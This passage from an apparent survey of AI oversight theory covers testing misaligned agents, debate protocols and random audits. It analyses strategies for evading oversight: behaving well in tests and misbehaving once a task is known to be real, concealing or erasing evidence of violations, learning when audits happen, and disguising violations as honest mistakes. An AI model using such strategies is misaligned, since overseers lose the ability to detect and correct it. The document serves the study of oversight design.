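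To make the agent wait, later episodes have to be more likely to be real. Suppose it delays misbehaving from one episode to the next. If the earlier episode was the real task, it gets −1 instead of R, a loss of R + 1. If the later one is, it gains R. Delay therefore pays when

chance of deployment next × R > chance of deployment now × (R + 1).

With R = 3, the agent prefers to wait only if each episode is more than 4/3 times as likely as the one before to be the real task. At exactly 4/3, it is indifferent. With at most nine tests and a ratio just above 4/3, the chance that an episode is the real task rises from about 2% for the first to 26.5% for the tenth. The misaligned agent then behaves well in the first nine episodes and misbehaves in the tenth, where it knows that no test is possible.

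The overseer never rejects this agent. The agent does the real task honestly 73.5% of the time and badly 26.5% of the time. Allowing more tests lowers the rate of bad work only to 25%, or 1/(R + 1) in general. If the agent had to do honest work more often than that, it would lose more by waiting than it gained, so it would misbehave earlier.

This reverses the usual rule of deterrence, that a bigger temptation needs a bigger sanction. An agent with more to gain from misbehaving will do more honest work to get the chance. With R = 99 the floor is 1%, but the rate is still about 10% with ten episodes and 1.6% with 100.

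### When the overseer can back out

Both lotteries require the overseer to do things they would rather not do when the time comes. Suppose 60% of agents are misaligned and G = 1. Deploying an untested agent then has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for the overseer.

Suppose that, under the rising draw, an overseer has run nine tests and must now deploy. Both types of agent behave well in tests, so nine good results leave the chance of misalignment at 60%. A misaligned agent knows that episode 10 is real and will misbehave. The overseer knows this too and refuses to deploy. But then episode 10 never takes place, and episode 9 becomes the last possible one. The agent would misbehave there, so the overseer refuses again, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier episode, back to the first.

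The uniform draw fails starting at the first episode. When it calls for zero tests, the overseer is supposed to release an untested agent but would much rather test it first. The agent expects the overseer to test anyway, so it treats episode 1 as a test and behaves well. The result reveals nothing, so the same reasoning applies to episode 2.

Proposition 5 generalizes this. If the agent has full memory and the overseer cannot commit, then in every equilibrium the overseer does no better by testing than if it had decided at the outset using only the 60% figure. Commitment here means deploying systems that will probably misbehave, whereas in an inspection game it meant carrying out audits that no longer seemed worthwhile. A developer seems unlikely to stick to a rule under which one model in ten is deployed untested, and a regulator seems even less likely to approve it.

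### Erasing the agent's memory

An overseer can also wipe the agent's memory between episodes, or run separate copies that all start from the same state. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) cites testing AI agents in simulation as one reason to study it, because an agent tested this way must act in the real world without knowing how it acted in the simulation.

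An agent without memory cannot plan to behave well for nine tests and then misbehave, because every episode looks the same to it. It can only choose one probability, x, of behaving well, and apply it everywhere. If the overseer runs N tests and deploys only after a perfect record, a misaligned agent's expected payoff is

x^N × (R − (R + 1)x).

The first factor is the chance of passing every test, and the second is the payoff once deployed. If x is 0, the agent never reaches deployment, and if x is 1, it reaches deployment and gets −1. The best choice is x = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). With R = 3 and nine tests, x is 0.675, and the agent passes all nine only 2.9% of the time.

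The table compares the three schemes for R = 3, G = 1 and at most nine tests. The last column gives the average over both types of agent, assuming that 60% are misaligned and that the overseer keeps to the announced rule.

| Scheme | Misaligned agent rejected | Deployed, behaves well | Deployed, misbehaves | Overseer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw, full memory | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.34 |
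| Rising draw, full memory | 0% | 73.5% | 26.5% | 0.68 |
| Nine tests, memory erased | 97.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.41 |

More tests lead the agent to behave better in each one, but they also give it more chances to misbehave. In the screening half of Proposition 1, Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect always outweighs the first, so the chance of passing keeps falling towards zero. To discipline the agent, the overseer relaxes the rule and deploys any agent that behaves well in at least slightly under 75% of a very large number of tests. The misaligned agent then aims just above the cutoff, almost always passes, and behaves well about 75% of the time in the real task.

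The main advantage of erasing memory is that screening no longer needs commitment (Proposition 2). In the example, two tests are enough. The misaligned agent behaves well half the time, so it passes both tests 25% of the time, and the overseer breaks even on deploying it. The overseer's expected payoff is 0.4, compared with zero under full memory and no commitment. This is the same payoff they would get if they could see each agent's type and deploy only the aligned ones.

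Disciplining a misaligned agent still requires commitment from the overseer. An overseer who believed the agent behaved well 75% of the time would deploy it regardless of its test results, so the agent would have no reason to behave well.

### Clues about what is real

All of this assumes that a test looks exactly like the real task. Proposition 3 relaxes that assumption for an agent without memory and an overseer who can commit. The agent now sees a clue in each episode, such as how realistic the files look. Screening still becomes nearly perfect with enough tests, provided that every clue the agent might see in deployment also appears in tests with at least some minimum frequency. The agent has to misbehave after some clue, or deployment would have negative value for it. With enough tests, that clue will come up many times, and the agent will eventually misbehave in a test.

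The overseer may need many tests, though. Suppose R = 3 in the formulas in the paper's appendix, and a clue correctly labels an episode as test or deployment 90% of the time. With nine tests, the agent behaves well whenever the clue points to a test and misbehaves whenever it points to deployment. It passes all nine tests 39% of the time, up from 3% without clues. The overseer needs about 100 tests to bring that figure back down to roughly 2%. If the clue is right 99% of the time, reaching 3% takes about 1,000 tests.

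Screening can fail completely if some clue appears only in deployment. Suppose the agent sometimes finds proof that a task is real, such as a payment that has cleared, and otherwise learns nothing. It can then behave well by default and misbehave only when it has proof. If proof turns up in a fraction q of deployments, this plan's expected payoff is 3q − (1 − q), which is positive when q is above 25%. Above that threshold, once there are enough tests, the agent behaves perfectly in every test, and running more makes no difference. The same threshold applies to the uniform draw with full memory, since above it the agent gains by waiting.

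Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, describe this agent as waiting for a green flag. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that the evaluation procedure may itself leak the information. Real deployments are long and detailed, so a 25% chance of finding proof does not seem hard to reach. This is probably the weakest point in the approach.

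### What the agent thinks of honest work

The model also assumes that the misaligned agent would rather not be deployed than do honest work. If honest work is instead worth +1 to it and misbehaving is still worth 3, each episode of waiting adds 0.1 to its expected payoff under the uniform draw. It then behaves well until episode 10 and does the real task honestly 90% of the time, whereas the same draw exposed the earlier agent immediately.

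For this agent, a constant chance of deployment works even better. If each episode has a 10% chance of being the real task and there is no maximum number of tests, behaving well always leads to deployment eventually and is worth 1. Misbehaving now is worth only 10% of 3, or 0.3. The agent therefore behaves well throughout, even with full memory, and the overseer needs no commitment because it always expects to gain from deploying the agent. For this to work, the chance of deployment per episode must be less than the value of honest work divided by the value of misbehaving, which is one-third here. If there is a known maximum number of tests, the argument behind Proposition 5 applies to this agent too.

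A sanction can make the difficult agent behave like the easy one. Suppose that failing a test lowers the payoff of the agent that gets −1 from honest work by S. Under the uniform draw, waiting one more episode adds a one-in-ten chance of honest work, which lowers its payoff by 1, and removes a one-in-ten chance of the sanction. If S is above 1, the agent waits until episode 10 instead of misbehaving in episode 1. The finding that uncertainty exposes misaligned agents without making them honest therefore depends on the overseer having no sanction beyond rejection.

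In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) give the overseer more power by letting it set a schedule of rewards, which can be as fine-grained as a training signal or as coarse as a list of permitted actions. Their agents can hide abilities but cannot fake them. In one example, the overseer sets permissions after an evaluation. The evaluation works very well if more capable agents are less biased, because an agent that hides its abilities then looks more biased than it is. If more capable agents are more biased, the evaluation doesn't help, and the overseer can do no better than to offer every agent the same permissions.

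An agent that values honest work exactly as much as not being deployed falls between one that likes such work and one that dislikes it. Kovařík and colleagues model this case with a coding assistant that has no memory and faces 1,000 tests, then 10,000 real uses. The misaligned assistant's best plan is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. It has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it does, it introduces ten vulnerabilities on average in real use. More tests would make those vulnerabilities rarer but leave the chance of passing almost unchanged, whereas for Chen and colleagues' agent, more tests would push that chance towards zero.

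### An agent that may not know or calculate

The agent also has to know how the overseer draws the number of tests. If it believes that every model gets at least nine tests, it will behave well in all nine, whatever the number drawn. An agent that suspects a test everywhere, as some language models seem to, will behave well in both tests and deployment for as long as the suspicion lasts, but the tests will never reveal that it is misaligned.

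An AI system also might not find the best strategy. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that finding it is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. In their experiments, a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny cases. But the games above take only a line or two to solve, and an agent can arrive at a good strategy without solving anything. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers wanted to keep digital organisms from replicating quickly, and checked their replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in every episode except the ones the researchers checked.

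A misaligned agent that does not adapt is much easier to catch. If the coding assistant simply wrote insecure code 1% of the time, fewer than one in 20,000 such assistants would pass 1,000 tests.

Kovařík and colleagues also warn that adding tests cannot always make the harm as small as an overseer likes. A misaligned agent may have a harmful action that the evaluator cannot tell apart from good behaviour. It would then never need to behave well, and no number of tests would expose it.

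Finally, the model ends when the overseer rejects an agent, but a developer would normally train another. Chen and colleagues mention that the threat of rejection may discipline a misaligned agent less if it expects a successor with similar aims. Training replacements also weakens screening. Under the uniform draw, each misaligned agent has a 10% chance of going straight to deployment, so a developer who went through ten of them would have a 65% chance of deploying at least one.

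## Checking one step of an argument: proof systems and debate

An overseer who doesn't know where a violation is likely to be can check steps at random, or can reward a second AI system for finding the bad step and have a person check only that one. The second approach is the idea behind *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

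"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. The first debater says Alaska. The second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full treatment would be a huge tree of points and counterpoints about beaches, climates and every other destination, but the judge sees only one path through it. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the winner on that path is the side the whole tree supports.

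Long calculations can be handled the same way. Suppose a debater claims to know the result of a million-step calculation. It states the intermediate result at the halfway point, its opponent says which half contains an error, and they repeat this with that half. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments.

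### What a debater gains from knowing the end

A debate has to end because the judge has limited time, but when it ends can decide who wins. In the holiday example, the judge favours Bali after the second statement, Alaska after the third and Bali again after the fourth. Irving and colleagues therefore want a debate to stop when one side has no further reply and resigns, even if the judge felt sure earlier.

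If the debate has a fixed limit instead, the debater with the last word can make a false objection that nobody will answer. A debater can also keep the dispute unresolved until time runs out. Irving and colleagues imagine a 100-statement debate about who wins a long game, in which the losing player can hold out for more than 100 moves. They propose rewarding a debater who admits that the question can't be settled in 100 moves and then proves it by holding out.

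Their one experiment gives a rough idea of how much it helps to speak last. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that saw only those pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The table shows how often the honest debater won.

| Pixels revealed | Last to move | Liar must name its digit at the start | Liar can change its digit |
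|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Liar | 83.8% | 51.0% |
| 4 | Honest debater | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 87.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 90.4% | 81.5% |

Speaking last gave a liar an advantage of about 3 percentage points if the liar had to commit to one claim, and 14 to 17 points if not. Requiring that commitment helped the honest debater much more than changing who spoke last. But the evidence in this experiment was pixels, which can't be false, so we can infer little from it about arguments in words.

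### One false step in T

Suppose an argument has T steps and exactly one is false. A judge who checks one step at random finds it with probability 1/T. With 1,000 steps, the probability is 0.1%, and checking 50 different steps raises it only to 5%. A dishonest debater needs only one false step to reach a false conclusion, and adding a second would make random checks more likely to find an error.

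An opponent that wins by finding the false step will search all 1,000 steps. If it finds the false step with probability s, the judge's single check exposes the error with the same probability, however long the argument is. Even a poor opponent that succeeds 10% of the time gives the judge the same chance of catching the error as 100 random checks.

Random checks can work well on mathematical proofs. The PCP theorem, a result in computer science, shows how to encode a proof so that reading three random bits of the encoded version gives evidence about whether the proof is correct. The encoding spreads any error widely, so the check doesn't depend on finding a single bad spot. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem fails when some steps depend on a black box, such as a person's judgement. Competition between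 two systems makes it possible again to check the argument with little work.

The judge then needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made of simple logic gates. One debater writes down the value at every gate, and a competent opponent points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. With a million gates, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which gate is in dispute and 3 more to check it. The paper also proves that, for the broad class of problems debate is meant to solve, the judge gains nothing by choosing at random what to read.

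### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 proposal allowed debaters unlimited computing power. In the 2023 version, an honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited power, and the judge needs far less. That is why the method is "doubly efficient". Its simplest form has three steps:

1. The prover writes out every step of its work.
2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong.
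3. The judge reads that step and the entries it depends on, and decides the whole debate on whether the step is right.

If the prover's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest critic can find it by redoing the work. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the work is.

The debate uses randomness because people's judgments differ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step asks whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. The prover states the probability that a human rater would see one, say three-quarters. The debaters then draw "flaw" or "no flaw" with that probability and continue from the result. They make the draw by combining a random number from each debater, so neither can control it. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could choose a series of outcomes that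 are each plausible but almost never occur together, a problem that the 2018 paper had left open.

If the critic disputes the three-quarters figure, the debate stops and the judge asks many human raters that one question. The prover wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters. So the lottery determines the outcome of uncertain judgements, while the critic decides which step to check and whether to end the debate early.

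The number of ratings needed grows with K², where K measures how much the final answer can shift when individual judgements shift slightly. If K stays small, the number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the work, T. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to T and the method saves nothing. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed question, because the judge has to detect a gap of one part in 600. These constants come from a worst-case proof, and a practical version would have to be much less precise.

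The theorem guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate about 65 times and taking the majority result raises that to roughly 95%. The theorem also assumes that a person with enough time could check the whole written argument, that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that people are not consistently wrong. When the system is in use, it doesn't consult human raters, and users trust the prover's answer unless the critic objects.

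### When neither side can find the flaw

Writing out every step takes a lot of work. A prover can instead state a few broad subclaims and expand only the one in dispute, but then it can hide an error where its opponent can't find it. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters.

A quick test can show that the product of two very large primes isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. A dishonest prover could claim that such a number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ten ranges and assert that no range contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one of these ten subclaims is false, but has to guess which. With one flaw, ten subclaims per round and six rounds, a critic that guesses every time has a one-in-a-million chance of following the flaw to the end, which is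 another case of the 1/T problem.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by having the second system, now called the *estimator*, give each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. The number of rounds is fixed in advance. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimate was and whether the prover named the right direction. In earlier rounds, the prover's reward depends on whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous one.

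Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false, so its average gain is zero. Betting that 90% is too high also averages zero, so the estimator protects itself by giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty.

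The paper proves that an honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least a fixed minimum on average, whatever the estimator does. It also proves that for every prover strategy, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to about that minimum times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, so a prover that lies more earns less. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover if each round has few subclaims, but each additional subclaim multiplies the computation it needs by at least eight.

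A "suitable" argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the main claim. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, where the overseer sets ρ. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the main claim is that most do. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A ten-step proof is more fragile because every step must hold. A 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the proof fails, so ρ is 10.

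The value of ρ determines how much the method improves on picking subclaims at random. The difference in reward between honesty and lying shrinks roughly as 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With six rounds and ρ at 4, training needs on the order of 4,000 debates to get a useful signal, compared with a million when a critic picks among ten subclaims at random. When ρ is also 10, as in the ten-step proof, the advantage disappears. True claims with only unstable arguments also lose, which makes the system less useful but doesn't reward lying. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors corrected this in the July 2026 version.

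### Objections and replies

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explained the original protocol on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research. Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. An overseer could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting good arguments that look similar, and the stability condition excludes any argument in which every step has to be right. Geoffrey Irving agreed and said that his team wanted more experiments with people and better datasets. His colleague Jacob Pfau thought that most people who knew of the problem should change their views significantly. Barnes's position seems stronger, since much technical work consists of long chains of steps that all have to be right.

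Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that a stronger prover could win dishonestly, and that the theory assumes two systems with similar knowledge, such as two copies of one model. This is a serious restriction, though a developer can meet it by using two copies.

Charlie Steiner raised the possibility that human judges are biased. If people consistently rate pleasant claims as probable, the prover can choose subclaims on which human judgements contradict each other, and the estimator loses whether it agrees with the humans or stays consistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and said that some protocols might be robust to some kinds of bias. The prover-estimator theorem does not protect against it.

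### What happened in training

The theorems describe an equilibrium, which training may never reach. The proof constructs the estimator with a form of gradient descent that nobody could run, because every step requires the correct answers. So the proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to train one.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) were the first to try training both the prover and the estimator. They used questions about long reading passages. Both roles started as the same small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with models of 3 and 8 billion. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The researchers trained the estimator on the judge's verdicts after every batch of debates, and the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

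Neither learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend, and its prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point stayed almost flat. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

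Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way gradient training works, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it, but their evidence doesn't establish this. With at most 100 batches in the main experiment, the prover had no more than about 20 updates, so it is not surprising that it barely changed. The debates were also shallow, and none tested obfuscated arguments. The study shows that correct incentives don't help a model that can't yet break a question into sensible parts, because the reward is then mostly noise.

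A simpler kind of debate has worked in training at a much larger scale. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to fool it, and accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a critic also argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and training with the judge alone.

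The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. A critic rewarded for persuading the judge will look for real errors only if that is the easiest way to win.

### Debates of different lengths, and debates that end by chance

Several experiments vary the number of debate rounds, and most find that extra rounds soon stop helping. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debated whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. Their agreement with the reference labels (1 is perfect) rose from 0.57 with no debate to 0.70 after one round and 0.73 after three, then fell to 0.72 after five. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested up to six rounds and found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two, and that a weaker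 judge became significantly worse after the second. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found no improvement from extra turns, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

The debaters in those four studies had no training in debate, so they may not have known how to use the extra rounds. Kenton and colleagues did train their debaters, and giving the first debater a rebuttal compensated for an especially weak judge.

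In all of these experiments the researchers set the length. They usually tell the debaters what it is, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), where the instructions specify three rounds. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), the judge decides after each turn whether to continue, up to a maximum. The debaters therefore don't know when the debate will end, but Irving and colleagues warned about this kind of stopping because the judge may feel sure too soon. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) has three fixed rounds (opening, rebuttal and final), but neither model sees the other's speech for the current round, so neither can answer the other's final speech.

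There appears to be no published experiment that ends debates at a random moment and measures the effect on honesty. The case for doing so rests on a weak analogy with repeated games. A random ending supports cooperation in a repeated game because another round is always possible, so a player who cheats now risks losing later rewards. Debaters are rewarded only once, at the end, so the only future threat to a liar is the opponent's next reply.

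A random ending preserves that threat. Suppose a false statement wins if nobody answers it, and the debate has a 5% chance of ending after each statement. A liar who would always win by lying in a known last turn now wins only 5% of the time, provided that the judge treats a refuted claim as a loss. If the liar can move on to a new claim after being refuted, it wins whenever it speaks last, which is about half the time. Similarly, in the digit experiment, having the last word helped a liar much less when it had to stick to one answer.

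The lottery has considerable drawbacks. It is just as likely to cut off an honest reply as a dishonest one, and it interrupts debates that narrow a dispute in stages. The million-step calculation takes 20 rounds to reach a checkable step. With a 5% chance of stopping after each round, only 38% of debates would get there. About 37% would stop within the first nine rounds, leaving the judge with a disagreement about nearly 2,000 steps or more.

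There are easier ways to deal with the advantage of speaking last. Irving and colleagues suggest having both debaters speak simultaneously, or running each debate twice with the order reversed. They also suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, because if it is still changing back and forth at the end, the debate was too short.

### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete plan for using debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends out a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre.

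The argument rests on four claims:

- Training has made the agent good at debate.
- Being good at debate means giving correct answers except in a small fraction of cases.
- That fraction stays small in use, because debate and retraining continue.
- The setting can tolerate that many errors.

This plan uses debate to check every answer and action rather than a sample, and simulates human judges to make this practical. The finished paper also has to pass several separate debates. If each debate had a 30% chance of exposing a serious flaw, ten independent debates would have a 97% chance of exposing it. But ten debates between copies of one model, before the same simulated judge, may well all miss the same flaw.

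The second claim depends on a protocol such as prover-estimator debate, and therefore on finding stable arguments. The first claim is more doubtful. Buhl and colleagues are uncertain whether gradient training can reach the equilibrium in a realistic amount of time. They also worry that a model could deliberately avoid trying certain strong strategies, so that training never reinforces them. Ruling this out would require what they call exploration guarantees, which nobody yet knows how to provide. They conclude that a strong safety case of this kind is not possible today.

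Even a complete version would only limit how often the agent is wrong. If the limit were one action in 1,000, an agent that took 10,000 actions could still take ten bad ones, and we have to assume it would choose the ten most damaging. Debate can find a single false step far more reliably than a random check, but this plan still works only where a few bad actions can't do serious harm.

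## Theory of concealment: when agents can hide violations or learn the draw

In the inspection models above, an audit has a fixed chance of recognizing a violation that the agent cannot change. An agent with access to a computer system may be able to lower that chance, for example by altering a log or working where the system keeps few records. It may also be able to find out which steps the overseer will audit. Gans and Holden add both possibilities to Becker's economics of crime and ask when random audits still deter violations.

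### The model

An agent chooses between an authorized action and an unauthorized one. If it takes the unauthorized one, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding the violation. Agents differ in how much they gain from a violation, and each kind of agent is a *type*. The overseer, whom Gans and Holden call the provider, commits in advance to a lottery over evaluators, some of which are more likely than others to expose a violation. The provider also writes the agent's training objective and so sets the size of the sanction.

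The simplest lottery has two outcomes, an audit with probability p or no check at all. Let g be the agent's gain, c the cost of the concealment it chooses, and d the probability that an audit finds the violation anyway. As in Becker's formula, the agent keeps its gain even if caught. A violation then pays when

g > c + p × d × S.

Suppose the sanction S is 10 and an audit happens with probability p. If the agent hides nothing, an audit always finds the violation, so the agent expects to lose 10p. Concealing the violation lowers the agent's payoff by 1 but reduces the chance that an audit finds it to 20%, so the total expected loss is 1 + 2p. This is less than 10p when p is above 12.5%, so the agent does better by concealing.

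| Audit rate | Does a violator hide the violation? | Chance of catching a violator | Gain above which a violation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | 5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | No | 10% | 1.0 |
| 20% | Yes | 4% | 1.4 |
| 50% | Yes | 10% | 2.0 |
| 100% | Yes | 20% | 3.0 |

The last column rises all the way down, so more auditing always deters more types. But the chance of catching a violator falls from 10% to 4% when the overseer doubles the audit rate from 10% to 20%, because concealment makes each audit only a fifth as effective. In general, this chance falls whenever d shrinks by a larger factor than p grows.

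This makes the number of violations an overseer catches a poor measure of how many occur. Suppose 40 of 100 agents gain 1.2 from a violation and the other 60 gain 3. At a 10% audit rate, all 100 violate and the overseer catches ten on average. At 20%, the 40 with less to gain stop, and the overseer catches an average of 2.4 of the other 60. Violations fall by 40%, but catches fall by 76%. If all 100 agents gained 3, catches would fall from ten to four with no drop in violations.

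Economists knew most of this about human offenders. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that when offenders can spend money to avoid being caught, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Gans and Holden also cite Sanchirico (2006), who argued that heavier sanctions lead people who keep offending to spend more on avoidance, and Langlais (2008), who showed that harsher policies can produce fewer arrests even as crime rises. In their own first two propositions, Gans and Holden prove that an agent that keeps violating hides at least as much when the audit rate rises, even if its options are all-or-nothing, as in the table. They also give the condition under which its chance of being caught falls.

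Concealment by an AI agent is a worse problem than concealment by a person, for two reasons. A tax evader pays an accountant, but an agent may hide its violations using the provider's computers, giving up little or nothing itself. Its concealment can also harm outsiders, for instance if it breaks into another system to hide a violation. An agent that continues to violate may conceal more when audits are more frequent, so the harm it does can rise with the audit rate.

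### How much auditing is enough

To deter an agent, the overseer has to make the violation unprofitable at every level of concealment the agent could choose. Rearranging the condition above gives the audit rate this takes:

p ≥ the largest value of (g − c)/d, divided by S.

Gans and Holden call this the *deterrence threshold*. Each *channel*, or route by which an agent could violate, has its own threshold, set by the type and the level of concealment that are hardest to deter. If the provider can make S as large as it likes, it can deter every type exactly when every threshold is finite. *A Repeated-Game Framework* for decentralized infrastructure (2026) uses a similar ratio of temptation to detection, and the hardest case also sets the requirement there.

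Rare random audits deter every type under three conditions:

- Some evidence of a violation survives any concealment that would be worth its cost.
- The agent cannot learn the result of the draw before it acts.
- The provider can raise the sanction beyond the loss of the task's reward.

The example meets all three if the agent can't discover the draw and no type gains more than 3. For an agent that gains 3, (g − c)/d is 3 if it hides nothing and (3 − 1)/0.2, or 10, if it conceals the violation. Concealment therefore more than triples the audits the overseer needs, but a larger sanction makes up for it. With S at 10, the overseer has to audit every step. Auditing 1% of steps is enough with S at 1,000, and 0.1% is enough with S at 10,000.

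Suppose the agent can also erase the evidence completely, which lowers its payoff by 2. An agent that gains 3 from a violation is then left with 1, whatever the audit rate and sanction. Even auditing every step with a sanction of a million doesn't deter it, because no evidence is left to find. Types that gain less than 2 won't erase the evidence, so the overseer can still deter them. For the others, the overseer has to raise the loss from erasure above 3, remove the option, or reduce the gain from violating.

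Keeping the log out of the agent's reach is the obvious way to stop it from hiding violations there. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, suggests this to companies whose agents can both take an action and change the only record of it. In a demonstration by Ghosh, a script rewrote an agent's transcript and hid two commands from a simple keyword-based judge that read it, but a signed log outside the agent's sandbox kept them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the chance to edit its transcript in 40 runs and never did.

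A finite threshold can still be impractically high. Suppose each unit of effort the agent spends on concealment halves the chance that an audit finds the violation, so some evidence always remains. For a gain of 10, the agent's best concealment uses eight or nine units, and p × S has to reach 512, compared with 10 if it couldn't hide anything. For a gain of 20, p × S has to exceed 500,000. A developer can write a number that large into a training objective, but it is less clear that it would have the intended effect. Gans and Holden accept that specifying a sanction need not change how an agent ranks its actions.

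False alarms make very large sanctions even less attractive. If audits sometimes flag honest work, an honest agent also loses something on average, so deterrence depends on how much more often violations fail an audit than honest work does. In the example with S at 1,000, concealed violations fail an audit 20% of the time. If honest work fails 5% of the time, the required audit rate rises from 1% to 1.3%. If honest work fails 19% of the time, it rises to 20%. An agent can therefore weaken deterrence without erasing the evidence, by making a violation look like an ordinary mistake. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) includes a cap on penalties for a related reason. Without one, a firm that bears none of the harm from false accusations would choose almost no audits and almost unlimited penalties.

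Choosing the evaluator at random can also deter exploits if the agent is risk-averse. Suppose honest work scores 6 under both a lenient and a strict evaluator, while an exploit scores 10 under the lenient one and 3 under the strict one. With equal odds, the exploit averages 6.5, so a risk-neutral agent uses it. A sufficiently risk-averse agent prefers the certain 6, and a provider may be able to build that aversion into the objective. This approach fails if the agent can give up 1 point to conceal the exploit and raise its strict score to 8, because the exploit then nets at least 7 under either evaluator. According to Gans and Holden, some finite degree of risk sensitivity deters the exploit exactly when its score, minus the points given up for concealment, is below the honest score under the evaluator that would expose it. Greater sensitivity may also lead the agent to hide more. They also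 warn that random scoring can even out measured performance while real performance remains uneven.

Sanctions may also have a practical upper limit, as they do for companies. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a firm caught by a regulator can pay to redesign its violation, and the regulator then has to detect the new version from scratch. When sanctions are bounded, the firm keeps redesigning in one possible equilibrium. Investment in better monitoring ends this only above a certain level, and below that level it may only add to the regulator's work.

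### Learning the draw

An agent that knows when it will be audited has no need to hide anything, because it can violate only when no audit is coming. If finding out costs the agent k, this plan has an expected payoff of (1 − p)g − k. To make it unprofitable, the overseer needs

p ≥ 1 − k/g.

The sanction does not appear in this formula because the agent never risks one. If the agent gains 3 from a violation and learning the draw costs 1.5, the overseer has to audit at least half the steps, however large the sanction. If learning the draw costs only 0.3, the minimum is 90%.

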